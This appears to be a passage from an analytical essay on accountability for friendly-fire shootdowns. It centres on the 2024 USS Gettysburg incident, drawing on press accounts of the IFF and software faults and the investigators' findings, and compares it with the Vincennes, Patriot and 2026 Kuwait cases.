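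Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, went down for about three hours that evening. The Houthis responded to the strikes sooner than expected, and the carrier strike group sent strike jets to help intercept drones and missiles. This surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

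When the jets came back, the Gettysburg's watch was changing shifts. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. Its IFF was malfunctioning, and so was the radar of the early-warning aircraft overhead. The watch team believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. Two F/A-18s appeared on their screens as "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

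The Gettysburg fired two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. universal time. The first jet's crew watched one of them climb, thinking it was meant for a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit. The second jet's pilot lit the afterburners, and the other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

On the Truman, a lawyer on the strike group's staff saw at 11:25 that one of the supposed missiles had a friendly symbol. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, who could cancel a shot on the admiral's behalf, gave no order to hold fire.

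Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, by Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives more detail about the equipment. He wrote before the investigation came out and relied on unnamed sources. By his account, one operator did get a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the ship reduced its radar coverage. When the radar found the jet again, somebody labelled it an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the report got stuck in the software.

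Eyer says the same program was holding up three kinds of message: IFF replies, reports based on radar emissions, and the Link 16 messages in which friendly aircraft give their own positions. Each could have identified the jet. Aegis also has a lock that prevents it from firing at an aircraft that has answered in Mode 5, but the lock works only if the reply arrives. As with Patriot, several safeguards that looked independent shared a weakness.

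### The four questions

The Navy's investigators did not use the two conditions, so the answers here apply the four questions to their findings and to Eyer's account.

The Gettysburg's identifications did not track the facts. The ship fired at two friendly jets in about a minute and had targeted a third, whereas after most accidents one can only estimate whether the next aircraft would have fared the same. Eyer says that ships under attack had to destroy anything they could not positively identify as friendly. Because the software was losing replies from friendly aircraft, this order endangered every returning aircraft. Nozick's second conditional probably held, since a crew that treated unknown objects as hostile was unlikely to hold fire on a real missile.

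It also failed to follow the relevant human reasons. As in the Patriot cases, nobody in the chain of command wanted to shoot down an American jet, so it hardly matters whose reasons one chooses. The Washington Times (2025) reports that investigators found the crew should have known from "multiple data points" that the jets were friendly. Eyer adds that a woman on the carrier said so on the air-defence circuit but did not press the point hard enough. On the Vincennes, the officer who called out that the aircraft might be an airliner got a raised hand and no further discussion. The Navy calls what was missing in 2024 "forceful backup", which means pressing a correction until somebody acts on it.

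It is harder to say who understood the system's limits. Operators on the Gettysburg had seen IFF fail repeatedly. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that they described out-of-date replies and replies that the system did not match with other data. But the crew had not properly reported these faults up the chain of command, and the watch on duty that night did not know that IFF was not working. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships as well.

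Eyer also says the Navy's engineering command, which supplies the software, had known since 2021 about the problem with reports of radar emissions and delivered the program without telling the ship about its faults. If so, knowledge and responsibility were divided between supplier and user, much as they had been for Patriot before 2003.

Hodges, as captain, clearly had to answer for the ship. The investigators described him as "possessing the ability to have understood and mitigated both" the faulty equipment and the weak proficiency of the watch. That is very close to the lenient reading of the tracing condition, so the Gettysburg passes on that reading. It probably fails on the strict reading, because the investigators attributed the shootdown partly to a false belief that IFF and Link 16 were working. Hodges needed to know only that a friendly jet might appear on his screens without an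 IFF reply, not which line of code was at fault, and his own operators could have told him that.

### How far the inquiry looked

The investigators judged Hodges by a stricter standard than Crowe had applied to Rogers. Crowe asked what Rogers believed and concluded that firing was prudent. The investigators in 2024 judged the decision on all the information available to Hodges and found it "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). Rogers would probably have done badly by that standard, since the airliner's altitude was available on a panel in front of him.

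The investigators also looked beyond the crew, criticising the shortened training, the time the cruiser had spent away from the group and the battle watch captain's delay. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who approved the report, wrote that "I failed to effectively assess the total risk" that had built up in the strike group. No senior officer wrote anything comparable in the published findings on the Vincennes or the Patriot shootdowns.

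The accounts differ on equipment. The report describes the IFF and Link 16 faults. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, forceful backup and cohesion, and does not mention equipment. The Aviationist says that no mechanical failure contributed, although the same article describes the IFF and radar malfunctions and the $55 million the Navy has since spent on correcting Aegis.

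Acquisition got the least public attention. Officials acknowledged the software faults and praised the contractors for fixing them quickly. The published findings do not establish who accepted the software with those faults, or whether anyone warned the ships. The investigators may have addressed these questions in the redacted passages.

The redactions also hide the punishments. Air Force Times writes that the Navy relieved Hodges in January 2025, but The Washington Times says he left after a standard two-year tour and that the report does not say whether the Navy removed him for cause. A senior officer told reporters that everyone involved had faced "accountability actions" and that he felt no obligation to publish them. It is reasonable to keep an individual sailor's punishment private, but if all the punishments are private, the next captain, or the next engineer to approve a faulty program,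 cannot tell whether anybody was held accountable for this shootdown. Investigators found that details of the shootdown had reached social media partly because the squadron's aircrew saw no corrective action and little accountability.

Eyer had predicted that the Navy would blame one captain and move on. Wikoff's statement and the training findings show that Eyer was too pessimistic, but Hodges still received the heaviest criticism, and no supplier or buyer of the software faced comparable public criticism.

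### More approvers, few who understood

The battle watch captain on the Truman was the kind of extra human check that many people want on automated weapons. The officer had authority to stop the shots, and people nearby had the right information. The check failed because the Navy lets an air-defence ship fire unless a superior forbids it. Under Patriot's rule after 2003, a battery instead holds fire until a superior agrees.

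Under Patriot's rule, an officer who took five minutes to act would have saved both jets, but would also have let through a ballistic missile with a range of 150 kilometres, which lands after about three minutes. Approval rules largely determine which mistake happens when the approver is slow, and do not give the approver better information.

| Repair | Did it get better facts to the person deciding? | Did it add someone who knows the weapon's faults and must answer for it? |
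|---|---|---|
| Air Force approval of Patriot launches | Yes, about friendly aircraft, but it takes time | It added an accountable approver, who need not know the faults |
| Patriot crews taught to question labels | Somewhat, if there is time to query | Crews know more, but soon move to other jobs |
| Patriot's software and IFF upgrade | That was the aim, but the 2016 tests were mixed | No |
| The Navy's research on decisions under stress | That was the aim | No, it concentrated on the people at the consoles |
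| Aegis fixes and new training after the Gettysburg | Probably, for IFF | Partly, through a new office and a fleet commander's admission |

The repairs mostly added approvers, information and training, which helped with tracking. Few created a lasting role for someone who understood the weapon's errors and expected to answer for them. Wikoff accepted responsibility only afterwards, and by his own account had not understood the risk beforehand. The Navy has also set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to carry the lessons of mishaps into training, according to Breaking Defense. An office can preserve knowledge when people change jobs, which the Army failed to do with its 1984 warning about Patriot's automatic mode. But this office's task is training, not deciding whether a ship or its software is fit for combat.

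Eyer says the engineering command decides which software faults it must fix before delivery, and the ship never learns which ones remain. He thinks this is usually acceptable, since most faults are trivial and operators might not understand the obscure ones. His account suggests a simpler repair, which is to give captains a signed list of the remaining faults, leaving out the obscure ones. If a one-line warning had said that friendly IFF replies may fail to appear, Hodges would have known not to treat silence as a sign of a missile, and it would have been fair to hold him accountable for ignoring the warning. Whoever signed the list would have known about the fault and been accountable for the decision to deliver the software with it.

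### Kuwait, March 2026

There are few official findings on the latest large friendly-fire incident. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that "Kuwaiti air defenses" mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait at 11:03 p.m. US Eastern time on 1 March, during Iranian attacks with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. It adds that all six crew members ejected safely and that the cause was under investigation.

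That statement doesn't establish which weapon fired, since "air defenses" could mean a ground battery or a fighter. Two unofficial accounts differ. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on three anonymous sources, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. The War Zone thought this plausible because of the damage to one of the jets, but could not confirm it. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) says that most people suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot.

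The statement also omits whether the F-15s' transponders answered, what the shooter thought the jets were, and who approved the shots. Without those facts, nobody can apply the tracking condition properly. The loss of three aircraft suggests a repeated mistake, as on the Gettysburg, but misidentifying the whole group once would have had the same result.

Whichever weapon it was, tracing is complicated by the American role. Both the F/A-18 and Patriot are American-made, and New Lines notes that the United States supplies the training as well as the hardware. The people who best understood the weapon may therefore have worked for a different government from the people who had to answer for its use, and an inquiry by either country alone could easily miss one of the two groups.

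On 4 December 2026 the United States lost an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz to another American aircraft, and the pilot ejected safely. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that a full investigation was still under way two days later, and that the Pentagon would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The new term fits cases where a pilot picks the wrong aircraft, but it fits the Tornado and Gettysburg cases less well because much of what went wrong there happened before anyone chose a target.
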